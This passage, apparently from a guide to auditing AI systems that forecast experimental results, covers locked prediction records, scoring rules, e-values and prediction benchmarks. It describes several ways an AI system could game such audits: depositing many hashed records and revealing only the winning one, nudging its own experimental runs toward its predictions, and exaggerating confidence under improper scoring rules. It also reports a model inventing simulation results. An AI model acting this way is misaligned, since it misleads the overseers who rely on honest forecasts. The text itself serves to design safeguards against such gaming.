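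Connecting it would not have helped much. The program was also supposed to recognise quantitative claims in a manuscript, but it found none in Lu's, which is full of them, and it read "50K tokens" as a temperature of 50 kelvin. Lu concludes that activating it as written would have been worse than having no gate, because people would have trusted it. It would also have acted too late for an audit, because it was designed to stop a paper from being built or published, and an experiment without a prediction could still have gone ahead.

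The missing gate probably does little to weaken Lu's main findings, because the most important predictions failed badly. In one experiment, the agent predicted that 65% to 85% of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, would follow a particular curve, but only 2 of 384 did. Someone who altered the records afterwards would be unlikely to have chosen that prediction. A successful prediction would be harder to trust. The first two prediction files have 14 May in their names, and the agent ran both experiments that evening, so the only evidence that the predictions came first may be a few hours' difference in a repository that Lu controls.

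To test a gate, the auditor can try to start one run with no record, another with a record for a different experiment, and a third with a record that someone has altered since the deposit. The gate should refuse all three and log each refusal. The test is worth repeating whenever the control software changes.

### When the system already knows the result

A receipt proves that the record is older than the run, but not that the system did not already know the result. The result might appear in a paper in its training data, or the system or its developer might have run a pilot experiment without reporting it. Researchers call the human version PARKing, short for "preregistering after the results are known."

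A known result can still be evidence for a hypothesis, as the precession of Mercury's orbit was for general relativity. But a system that recalls a result has not shown that it could derive one, and knowing the result lets it adjust the prediction it records for each rival.

A system may have already seen the result if its prediction is more precise than the hypothesis allows. For example, product inhibition alone does not imply that the rate will fall to exactly 62%, so predicting that figure without a measured binding strength is a warning sign. Another is predicting published experiments much better than new ones. The auditor can also change a detail of a published procedure that should alter the outcome, and check whether the prediction changes. None of this is conclusive, since the system may know the chemistry well. The best protection is to choose an experiment that nobody has done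 and give the system no access to the laboratory until the record is locked.

Ensuring that predictions are made before the experiment is difficult when the experiment is about AI models, because anyone can privately test an available model first. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a solution for studies that use a language model to label data, where researchers may keep changing the prompt until the labels support their claim. The researcher registers the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a rule for which future models qualify, then runs the study on the first qualifying model released afterwards, which nobody could have tried in advance.

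Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries and judged which of two consecutive days had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

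In the review task, 17 of the 23 hacks that worked on one model (73.9%) failed on the next, as did 32 of 44 (72.7%) in the diary task. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on its predecessor failed on it. Real effects that they added to the diary data survived a change of model about as well as they survived a repeat with the same model. Someone who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about 10 days for the next model.

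The 53% threshold is low. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would reach it about 31% of the time, so many of the diary hacks may have been luck and would not be expected to recur. In the diary task, 24% of all valid results reached the threshold, compared with 27% of those where the same combination had just worked on the previous model. Searching for a good prompt therefore gained the researcher almost nothing. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some of the advantage carried over to the next model, though the numbers are small.

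If waiting for a new model isn't practical, the researcher can at least disclose earlier attempts. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for this. The researcher records the exact model version, the settings, the full text of every prompt, the main outcome, the statistical test, and how they will handle refusals and malformed answers. If the design depends on early results, they also include the rules for adapting it, such as adding 500 tokens of context if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%.

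The template also requires researchers to report their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried and on which models, and to declare that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro tested whether mentioning a number beforehand pulls a language model's estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other choices, the results ranged from an effect in the opposite direction to one stronger than people usually show. The pilot history matters because a researcher could have reported almost any conclusion by picking a few of these combinations.

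Vaccaro argues for the template but does not test whether it improves research, and concedes that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form. Lies about pilot history are easier to catch if the researcher is an AI system that can reach models and instruments only through logged accounts, because an auditor can check the declared history against the logs.

### When only the successful record appears

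Someone can also lock many records and reveal only the best one. Ten experiments with two possible outcomes each have 1,024 possible sets of results, so a system that deposits a confident record for each set is certain to have one that predicts all ten correctly. Depositing only hashes makes this easier to hide, because nobody else can see that the records contradict each other.

Outsiders might notice unopened deposits or gaps in the numbering. To prevent the trick, the gate should accept only one current record for each run, and the auditor should keep a numbered list that nobody can delete from. At the end, every record has to be opened and matched with an outcome or an explanation of why no run took place. Registries already have partial safeguards. According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes plans public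 after an embargo.

Lu's project kept a catalogue of this kind, including abandoned ideas. It lists 18 completed studies, 17 of them negative. Someone who read only about the one success would get a very different impression of how well physics predicts the behaviour of language models.

Registering a study publicly does not guarantee that its results will be published. Choi cites an estimate by Ensinck and Lakens (2023) that nearly half of the preregistrations on the Open Science Framework remain unpublished, and that a quarter are unpublished because the authors found no clear positive result. Registered Reports address this by having a journal review the plan and promise to publish before anyone collects data. Choi also discusses a study by Scheel and colleagues (2021), which found that Registered Reports had a lower rate of positive results than standard papers.

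Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, so the comparison can't show that the format alone caused the gap. But Scheel and colleagues calculated that, without selective reporting or flexible analysis, more than 90% of the hypotheses in standard papers would have to be true to explain the gap. The studies would also need a better than 90% chance of detecting a true effect. Choi considers both figures implausible.

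The evidence for ordinary preregistration is weaker. One study by van den Akker and colleagues found no evidence that it prevents researchers from searching for significant results or inventing hypotheses after seeing the results. A 2023 paper by Protzko and colleagues credited preregistration and other practices with making findings highly replicable, but it was retracted after critics pointed out, among other problems, that the team had not preregistered that claim. For the audit, the lesson from Registered Reports is to commit before the run to including the outcome in the auditor's report, whatever it is.

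### When the system that predicts also runs the experiment

A locked record fixes the prediction but not how someone runs the experiment or reads the result. If the AI system that wrote the record also runs the experiment, its choices can bring the result closer to the prediction, even unintentionally. A technician who expects the rate to fall might repeat a reading that looks too high but accept one that looks low, and an AI system can do the same.

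The remedy is to have others run the experiment and analyze the data. The laboratory receives the procedure but not the predictions. Its instruments send the raw data straight to storage that the predicting system cannot change. An analyst then runs the locked analysis program on the data, which is labeled to conceal which flask is which. The predicting system learns the outcome only after the auditor has scored the record. A second copy of the same system is not a separate party if it can read the first copy's predictions or exchange messages with it.

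Separate analysis also catches honest mistakes. In Lu's study, where one agent did everything, an early version of the analysis included filler that the software had added to make short texts the same length. On average, 84% of the analysed positions were filler. One prediction was that two measurements would have a correlation of at least 0.40. The first analysis gave 0.52, but without the filler the correlation was 0.05. Because the threshold was already fixed, the corrected result was clearly a failure. The locked record did not help reveal the error, but an independent analyst working from the raw data might have found it before the first version appeared.

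Full separation is not always possible, because in some automated laboratories the system that proposes experiments also controls the equipment. In that case, the auditor can lock the sequence of commands along with the record, so that the system cannot adjust the run as readings come in. The auditor can also have another laboratory repeat a random sample of the experiments. If the system's predictions succeed noticeably more often in its own runs than in the repeats, the auditor should rely on the repeats until someone finds the cause.

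## Scoring the record when the outcome arrives

After the analyst has classified the result, the auditor opens the record and calculates two scores. The likelihood ratio shows which hypothesis the result favours, and the forecast score shows how well the system predicted the result. The auditor should report them separately, because a forecast can be good even when the conclusion about the hypotheses is wrong.

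In the catalyst example, the system's overall forecast gave a fall in the rate a probability of 0.45, no change 0.475 and a rise 0.075. The scores for each possible result are:

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Weight of evidence for inhibition | Probability of inhibition afterwards | Log score of the forecast | Brier score of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 8 to 1 for inhibition | 9.0 decibans | 89% | 1.15 bits | 0.53 |
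| Unchanged | 5.3 to 1 for death | −7.3 decibans | 16% | 1.07 bits | 0.48 |
| Rises | 2 to 1 for death | −3.0 decibans | 33% | 3.74 bits | 1.28 |

The forecast scores about the same whether the rate falls or stays unchanged, although these outcomes favour opposite hypotheses. It scores very badly if the rate rises, an outcome that barely distinguishes between the hypotheses.

### Comparing the hypotheses

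A fall had a probability of 0.80 under product inhibition and 0.10 under catalyst death, so it favours inhibition by 8 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. The system started with odds of 1 to 1, so it ends with 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%. A chemist who started with odds of 1 to 9 for inhibition would end with 8 to 9, or 47%. The auditor should publish the ratio as well as the final probability, so that readers who started with different odds can calculate their own result.

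The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 10 to 1 is 10 decibans, 100 to 1 is 20, and 2 to 1 is about 3. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) uses the same unit to measure how much each new result changes a language model's confidence in a biological hypothesis.

If the record contains full curves instead of three outcomes, the likelihood ratio is the height of one curve at the observed reading divided by the height of the other.

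### Scoring the forecast

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to what happened. With base-2 logarithms, the system scores −log₂ 0.45 = 1.15 bits if the result is a fall. Lower scores are better. A system that was certain of the right result would score 0, and one that gave all three outcomes equal probability would score 1.58 whatever happened.

To calculate the Brier score, the auditor subtracts 1 from the probability given to the outcome that happened and 0 from each of the others, then squares the differences and adds them up. If the result is a fall, the score is (0.45 − 1)² + 0.475² + 0.075² = 0.53. For yes-or-no questions, Igoe and colleagues square only the error for "yes", which halves the score, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.

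Both are proper scoring rules, so a system maximizes its expected score by stating what it believes. Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, a rule that awards the system the probability it gave to the actual result rewards exaggeration. Under that rule, a system that believes the catalyst forecast would expect 0.43 points for reporting it honestly, but 0.475 for claiming to be certain that the rate will not change.

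The proof for the Brier score is short. Suppose the system believes that an event has probability q but states p. Its expected score, counting only the error for "yes", is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The system's statement doesn't affect the last term, so the system does best by stating p = q, which makes the first term zero.

For the log score, let q₁, q₂ and so on be the probabilities the system believes, and p₁, p₂ and so on those it states. Compared with honesty, its statement costs it an expected

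q₁ log₂(q₁/p₁) + q₂ log₂(q₂/p₂) + …

This sum is never negative, because the natural logarithm of a number is never greater than the number minus 1. It is zero only when every stated probability equals the believed one. A system that believes the catalyst forecast but states 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 would expect a score of 1.51 bits instead of 1.31.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score. If the system gave the actual outcome a probability of 0.001 rather than 0.01, its log score worsens from 6.6 to 10.0 bits, while its Brier score hardly changes. If it gave that outcome a probability of 0, its log score is infinite, so the auditor should require a small minimum probability for every outcome.

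The log score suits this audit because it uses the same scale as the weight of evidence. If a fall is observed, inhibition's prediction receives a penalty of 0.32 bits and death's prediction a penalty of 3.32 bits. The 3-bit difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 8 to 1 in favor of inhibition.

Even under a proper scoring rule, a system can improve its average score by choosing experiments with obvious results. The auditor should therefore compare systems only on the same experiments.

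### What the result leaves untested

The forecast score can't show whether the system attached each prediction to the right hypothesis. Because the two hypotheses in the catalyst record started with equal probabilities, swapping their predictions would leave the overall forecast unchanged, and a fall would still score 1.15 bits.

A mistake in only one prediction can be just as hard to detect, because the result tests only the prediction recorded for the true hypothesis. Suppose that traces of water kill the catalyst and that the product always carries some water. Adding product would then slow the reaction from the start even if the catalyst is dying, and catalyst death would imply the same probabilities as inhibition, including 0.80 for a fall. The correct likelihood ratio would be 1 to 1, but the record gives a fall only 0.10 under catalyst death, so the ratio calculated from it would be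 8 to 1.

Repeating the experiment would not expose the error. The rate falls in about 80% of runs if inhibition is true, as the record predicted, but it falls just as often if catalyst death is true, and the record counts those falls as evidence for inhibition too. After three falls in a row, the odds calculated from the record would be 512 to 1 in favour of inhibition. The system's forecasts would even improve, because it would become confident in inhibition and so expect a fall about 80% of the time.

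A second chemist who independently derives each prediction before the run might think of the water and catch the error. Another remedy is to simulate, for each rival, a world in which it is true. The best-performing method in the benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues did something similar. It treated each mechanism's simulated result in turn as the real one and scored all 20 mechanisms against it.

An auditor can check the record against such simulations. If the rate falls in eight of ten simulated runs with a dying catalyst, the stated probability of 0.10 is almost certainly wrong, because at that probability eight or more falls would occur in fewer than one in a million sets of ten runs. The auditor can also score the prediction. In the example with water, the recorded prediction for catalyst death would average 2.87 bits per simulated run, while an accurate prediction would average 0.88.

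A simulator that omits the water will reproduce the system's mistake. If that is a concern, a chemist can sometimes test the prediction in the laboratory on a case where the rival hypothesis is known to be true, for example by adding product to a similar catalyst that is known to die and not to be blocked by its product. If the rate falls there too, the prediction for catalyst death needs correcting.

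### Results that no hypothesis expected

If the rate rises, the recorded predictions favour catalyst death by 2 to 1. Reporting only that ratio would be misleading, because a rise had at most a 10% chance under either hypothesis.

The option "none of these hypotheses" allows for this. Suppose the system had given that option a probability of 0.10 and each rival 0.45, and had assigned each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3 under "none of these hypotheses". To update, the auditor multiplies each option's probability by the probability of a rise under that option, then divides by the sum of these products. "None of these hypotheses" goes from 10% to 33%, catalyst death stays at 45%, and inhibition drops to 22%. If the rate had fallen instead, "none of these hypotheses" would have dropped to about 8%.

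One surprise is weak evidence that the list is incomplete, since the original forecast gave a rise a probability of 0.075. A series of surprises is more serious. If the catalyst forecast is right, the log score should average 1.31 bits, and the average over 20 independent runs would typically differ from that by about 0.15 bits. An average of 1.8 bits would differ by more than three times that amount. In that case, either a recorded prediction is wrong or the true explanation is missing from the list, and the auditor should ask for new hypotheses before running more experiments.

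### Adding up evidence from several experiments

Ratios from successive experiments multiply, so their weights in decibans add. If the rate falls in one experiment and is unchanged in the next, the weights are 9.0 and −7.3. They sum to about 1.8 decibans for inhibition (1.7 from the rounded figures), a ratio of only 1.5 to 1.

The system must update its overall forecast as evidence arrives. After the rate falls once, it should give inhibition a probability of 0.89, which raises its forecast of a fall in an independent second run from 0.45 to 0.72. If the rate falls again, that forecast's log score is 0.47 bits.

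Multiplying the original ratios is correct only if the experiments are independent under each hypothesis, and two runs with product from the same bottle are not. If the catalyst death hypothesis is true, a first fall most likely means that something in the bottle harmed the catalyst, so the second run will probably fall too. A second fall might then have a probability of 0.70 under catalyst death and 0.85 under inhibition. The two falls together would favour inhibition by about 10 to 1, rather than the 64 to 1 that multiplication would give.

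The exact solution is to write a new record before each run, with probabilities that take the earlier results into account. *Position* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for AI systems that call a tool repeatedly and receive correlated answers. One of its suggestions is tempering, which means weakening each update, for example by counting only half the decibans. Tempering is less exact than writing a new record, but useful when nobody knows how strongly the results depend on one another.

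The system may look at each result before choosing the next experiment. This doesn't bias the likelihood ratio as long as the system locks its predictions for each experiment before that experiment runs.

### Stopping when the evidence looks strong

A laboratory may also want to stop an experiment as soon as the evidence is convincing. Ordinary significance tests use a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Someone who checks the p-value after every run and stops when it is low enough will find false effects too often. In *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) connect this practice to the recent failures of many scientific findings to replicate.

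One recommended remedy is the e-value, a number that cannot be negative and that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. The likelihood ratio of a fixed rival hypothesis to the one under test is an e-value. If catalyst death is true and the record describes it correctly, the ratio of inhibition to catalyst death is 8 with probability 0.10, 0.1875 with probability 0.80, and 0.5 with probability 0.10. Its average is 0.80 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 1.

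*Betting on Bets* (2026) describes the usual interpretation, in which a sceptic bets against the catalyst death hypothesis. The sceptic starts with one pound and stakes everything on each run, after which the money is multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If catalyst death is true, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the sceptic's money ever reaches 20 pounds is at most 1 in 20. As *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains, this limit holds whatever rule the experimenter uses to decide when to stop.

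The true chance of wrongly reaching 20 to 1 is often below the 5% limit. With at most three independent runs, the catalyst record would wrongly reach 20 to 1 in favour of inhibition about 1.2% of the time. The chance is lower because the laboratory may run out of time before the ratio reaches 20, and because a ratio that passes 20 usually jumps straight to 64. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap between the true chance and the limit for experiments of limited length.

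The protection disappears if someone adjusts a hypothesis to fit each result. Suppose the inhibition hypothesis has two versions. The tight-binding version gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the loose-binding version gives them 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. If a defender of inhibition picks whichever version fits better after every run, the ratio averages 0.98 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 1.68 when catalyst death is true, so inhibition tends to gain support even though it is false. *Anytime valid and asymptotically optimal inference driven by predictive recursion* (2023) makes the general point that a likelihood ratio maximised after seeing the data is not an e-value.

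The protection also depends on the prediction for the hypothesis under test. In the water example, the ratio would average about 6.5 if catalyst death were true, so the sceptic would soon get rich by betting against a true hypothesis.

### POPPER, a system built on e-values

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system of AI agents that uses e-values. In one example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling molecule.

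One agent proposes a test that should find no effect if the gene has no such role. The agent sees only descriptions of the available datasets, such as column names, to keep it from tailoring the test to the data. A language model then checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the analysis, which produces a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value and multiplies the e-values together. For an error limit of 10%, it accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10.

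The published figures for ZAP70 match the conversion e = 0.5/√p. The first test found nothing (p = 1.0), so the total was 0.5. The second had a p-value of 0.0088, which gives an e-value of 5.3 and a total of 2.67. The third failed to produce a p-value. The fourth had a p-value of 0.00047, which gives an e-value of 23, and the total reached 30.78. That figure is correct only if the failed third test also halved the total, which is a cautious way to treat a failure.

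To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their datasets so that no real relationship remained. They used hypotheses from published research in several fields (DiscoveryBench) and hypotheses about which genes regulate interleukin-2 or another immune molecule, interferon-gamma. With a limit of 10%, the shares of false hypotheses that each method accepted were:

| Method | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
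|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| Likelihood ratios estimated by a language model | 15.2% | 1.6% | 18.0% |

POPPER slightly exceeded the limit on DiscoveryBench, but by much less than its results varied between repeated trials. It accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. Fisher's method accepted more of them, but it assumes independent tests and gives no protection against stopping early.

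The relevance check mattered because an irrelevant test can find a real pattern that has nothing to do with the hypothesis. In the audit's terms, the system has then misstated what would happen if the hypothesis were false. The check was imperfect. It rated 85% of a sample of proposed tests as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%. Tests without a proper logical link to the hypothesis accounted for 17% of the failures that Huang and colleagues analysed.

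The mathematical guarantee therefore depends on the agents' competence. The main results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Both models are outdated, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes.

POPPER also tests each hypothesis only against the claim that there is no relationship. A high total is evidence that ZAP70 is related to interleukin-2, but it doesn't favor one account of that relationship over another. A prediction record contains probabilities for every rival, so the auditor can multiply likelihood ratios directly instead of converting p-values. Likelihood ratios that came from a language model performed poorly, which is a reason to have someone check the recorded probabilities before the run.

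### How many experiments it takes to compare two systems

A few runs can separate two hypotheses. If inhibition is true and the record is right, each independent run adds an average of 6.0 decibans, so about four runs should take the evidence past 100 to 1.

Comparing the forecasting ability of two AI systems takes far more experiments. Both systems forecast the same experiments, and the auditor subtracts one system's log score from the other's each time. Suppose one system is better by an average of 0.2 bits, and the difference has a standard deviation of 1.2 bits across experiments. After n experiments, the uncertainty in the average, called the standard error, is 1.2/√n. The auditor therefore needs n = (2 × 1.2/0.2)² = 144 experiments for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero.

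Even then, the auditor has about a 50% chance of seeing a gap that large, because the measured average is as likely to fall below 0.2 bits as above it. Raising the chance to 80% requires about 290 experiments. If the true difference is 0.1 bits, the auditor needs four times as many experiments in each case.

At one experiment a day, 144 experiments would take almost five months. Simulated experiments are faster, though a system that forecasts a simulator well may do worse in a laboratory. The auditor can also compare the systems' derivations for each rival hypothesis, which gives several predictions to check per experiment instead of one result. An auditor with only ten outcomes can report the scores but should not rank the systems by them unless the gap between scores is very large.

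The 144 experiments also need to be reasonably independent. Twelve variations on each of 12 reactions would provide less information, because a system that misunderstands one reaction will probably get all 12 variations of it wrong.

### Who should update the beliefs

After each result, either the AI system or the auditor can update the probabilities of the hypotheses. Filbry and colleagues argue for letting the system do it. Their tests included the game Twenty Questions and the invented proteins described earlier.

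With reasoning turned off, none of the five models tested followed Bayes' rule, the rule for multiplying odds by likelihood ratios. In both tests, they ended up giving the true answer, on average, at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that applied the rule and chose its own experiments. In one example with four protein classes, Gemma 4 31B picked the right class without reasoning but gave it a probability of 0.643, whereas with reasoning it gave the correct probability of 0.967.

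When Gemini 2.5 Pro could not run code, it invented simulation results that could be far from the truth. In one example, it gave 0.847 to a class whose correct probability was 0.261. When Filbry and colleagues told it not to simulate, it gave exactly 0 to two classes whose correct probabilities were 0.162 and 0.261, a particularly damaging mistake because no later evidence can raise a probability of 0. Once the model could run code, all four of its probabilities were within 0.015 of the correct ones.

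Filbry and colleagues also re-examined BED-LLM, a program that asks a language model only narrow questions and does the rest of the probability calculation itself. In Twenty Questions, three recent reasoning models guessed the animal about as often without the program as with it, and sometimes more often without it. Filbry and colleagues conclude that such programs may no longer be necessary, though they would still keep an explicit list of the current probabilities for people to inspect. But guessing the animal is a lenient test, because a player can win with badly wrong probabilities if those probabilities rank the animals in roughly the right order.

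Other studies also find that better models have more of this ability, but they find it less reliable. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Atkinson and colleagues, 2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. *BayesBench* (Jiang, Efroni and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend among seven fairly small models, which matched the correct answer only occasionally. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), two language models stated their starting probabilities and likelihoods, then gave final probabilities that were consistently lower than those numbers implied, though usually only slightly.

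The order and grouping of the evidence can also matter, though they should not if a model follows the rule. Igoe and colleagues measured how far a supporting and a refuting result moved a model when presented together, and compared that with the sum of their separate effects. For the open model Qwen3 without reasoning, the two differed by 7.5 decibans, nearly as much as the weight of a fall in the catalyst example.

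Papamarkou and colleagues propose that language models supply predictions while separate software tracks the probabilities and chooses what to do next. They concede that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, and that the software will make errors if its estimate of how reliable the model's messages are is wrong.

The auditor should compute the update from the locked record, which already contains every number needed. A spreadsheet will give the same answer each time. Filbry and colleagues' argument is more relevant to agents that must work out the likelihoods as they go. It gives an auditor no reason to replace arithmetic with a model's answer, especially when the model may be biased toward one of the hypotheses.

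It is still worth asking the system for its own updated probability before it sees the auditor's. Suppose that after a fall it gives inhibition 70% instead of the 89% its record implies. It has then treated the result as favouring inhibition by only 2.3 to 1, rather than the recorded 8 to 1. It may have made an arithmetic mistake, or the recorded ratio may never have matched its actual estimate.

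The system might also have noticed something that the recorded outcomes leave out, such as the solution turning brown. That could be a good reason for doubt, but it belongs in the next record, with a probability under each hypothesis.

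## How accurately current AI systems predict experimental results

An auditor needs reference points to interpret a log score. In the catalyst experiment, a system that gave all three outcomes equal probability would score 1.58 bits. If the record's probabilities are right, even a chemist who already knew why the reaction slows down would average about 0.90 bits, because the reading itself is partly unpredictable. The best achievable average would then be about 0.90 bits rather than 0, and a system that averaged 1.15 bits over many such experiments would be more than halfway there from the equal-probability score.

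For most experiments, nobody knows the best possible score, so the practical way to judge a system is to compare it with people and other AI systems on the same or similar experiments.

### Experiments in physics, chemistry and biology

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 405 questions about the results of real experiments, half in biology and the rest in physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions from papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025, to keep the answers out of the models' training data. The models could not search the web. About 40% of the questions were multiple choice, 32% asked for an answer in words, and 28% asked for a number, which counted as correct if it fell within a range set by an expert.

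One question was about three copper catalysts that break down hydrogen peroxide. The correct option, which few people would guess from general chemistry, was that at 0 °C the copper-on-clay catalyst at first made the reaction slower than it was with no catalyst.

Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, supplies data for training and testing AI models. The leaderboard on Scale AI's *SciPredict* page gives these scores:

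| Correct answers | Models |
|---|---|
| 22% or more | Gemini 3 Pro (25.3%), Claude Opus 4.5 (23.1%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (22.6%), Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash (both 22.2%) |
| 18% to 22% | GPT-5.2 (20.6%), o3-mini (19.8%), DeepSeek V3 (19.2%), Llama 3.3 70B (18.2%) |
| Under 18% | o3 (17.9%), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B (both 17.0%), Qwen3 235B (16.6%), o4-mini (16.2%), Llama 3.1 8B (14.7%) |

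Human experts got about 20% right. Someone who guessed at random on the multiple-choice questions and missed all the others would get 10% to 13%, so the weakest model did little better than chance.

The experts did much worse in chemistry (9%) than in biology (23%) or physics (26%). Gemini 3 Pro scored about 26% in chemistry, which accounted for almost all of its overall lead over the experts. But the experts may have been poorly matched to the questions. Sehwag and colleagues tried to give each question to someone who worked in that area, yet their list of specialisms includes zoology for quantum physics and educational technology for catalysis. An auditor who wants a human baseline should find people who know the specific kind of experiment.

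The leaderboard lists only these 15 models, so it has no scores for newer systems such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. A high score from a newer model would also be harder to interpret, because its training data may include some of the papers.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

The models also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were and how feasible it was to predict the result without running the experiment. Neither rating indicated whether their predictions were right. The models were right about 20% of the time whether they rated a result easy or impossible to predict, whereas the experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they rated impossible to predict to about 80% on those they rated very predictable.

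The experts answered only 20% of the questions correctly overall. Their 80% accuracy at the top rating therefore covers at most a fifth of the questions, unless their accuracy at some middle rating was below 5%.

The experts may also have been able to consult the literature, while the models had to rely on memory. In one published answer, an expert estimated a ratio from a particle collision experiment as 0.4, at the top of the accepted range of 0.25 to 0.40, and rated the question very feasible. The explanation cited specific figures from two earlier papers, one of them on a previous phase of the same experiment.

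The models did better on questions that the experts considered more predictable, but not on those that the models themselves rated more predictable. An auditor could therefore ask a specialist before each experiment how predictable the result is, and report the system's scores separately for experiments rated easy and hard to predict.

Language models' confidence does sometimes track their accuracy. The abstract quoted in Human Progress' *LLMs surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that models beat experts at predicting neuroscience results on BrainBench, an earlier benchmark, and were right more often when they were more confident. Whether a system's confidence tracks its accuracy has to be checked in the field where it will be used.

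How an auditor asks for a prediction also affects the score. When Sehwag and colleagues removed the options from multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell for nearly all the models. A prediction record lists the possible outcomes, so its scores are not comparable with scores on open questions. Giving the models background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and the facts helped even when a model already knew them. Background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered accuracy.

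### Changes to machine-learning programs

Machine-learning experiments can take only minutes, so it is practical to test recent models on hundreds of them. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues started with working programs for eight past contests on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed 288 changes to these programs. Half the time the researchers asked for an improvement, and the other half for a plausible change that would make the program worse.

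Bansal and colleagues ran each change once and dropped 19 because the run failed or a prediction was missing. For the other 269, five models received the program, its current score and the exact code of the change, and predicted the new score. To combine contests with different scoring systems, the researchers divided every score change by the standard deviation of the score changes in that contest, so one unit in the table is one standard deviation. The last column is the second column divided by the third.

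| Model | Share of variance explained (R²) | Average rise in prediction per unit of actual change | Correct direction | Average rise in actual change per unit predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | 0.62 |

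All five models predicted the direction of the score change more accurately than a rule that always predicts a decline. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so that rule would have been right at most 57% of the time.

Some results were easy to foresee. In a contest to predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed, Claude Fable 5.1 proposed telling the program whether the giver's username was known. Presumably a giver is known only if somebody gave a pizza, so this nearly reveals the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96 units, and the actual improvement was 2.75. Kimi K3 nevertheless predicted a decline. In a contest to identify dog breeds, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger constraint on part of the program, intending to make the program worse. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted a decline of 1.29 units, but the score improved by 1.00.

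Bansal and colleagues conclude that all the models underestimate large changes in the score. When the score improved by 2 units, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average and Kimi K3 about 0.5. But any forecaster with incomplete knowledge will show this pattern. Suppose half the modifications of a certain type improve the score by 2 units, half do nothing, and nobody can tell which are which. The best prediction for each modification is then 1, half the size of the actual improvements.

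The last column shows that for each extra unit of change Claude Opus 5.5 predicted, the actual change was only about 0.8 units larger, and the other models' predictions were even more exaggerated. An auditor who scaled the forecasts up to correct for underestimation would therefore make them worse. Scaling Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts down by about a fifth would probably have improved them.

Accuracy varied greatly between contests. Claude Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94% of the variance in results for a contest to detect toxic comments but 39% for one on dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 2% to 81%. Some of this variation is chance, because each contest had only about 34 changes, but an average over many kinds of experiment is clearly a poor baseline for any one kind. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest increased the share of variance Claude Opus 5.5 explained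 from 35% to 49%, so a fair comparison between systems needs comparable settings.

Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models are too optimistic about experiments they proposed themselves. After allowing for each model's general optimism, a model rated its own ideas only 0.01 units higher than the other models did (95% interval −0.06 to 0.08). However, the prompt didn't say who had proposed the idea, and a system that has spent a long conversation defending one hypothesis might be less impartial.

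Since each change ran only once, some of the variance is noise that no forecaster could predict. The contests are also old and public, so the models' training data may include accounts of what worked in them.

### Survey experiments

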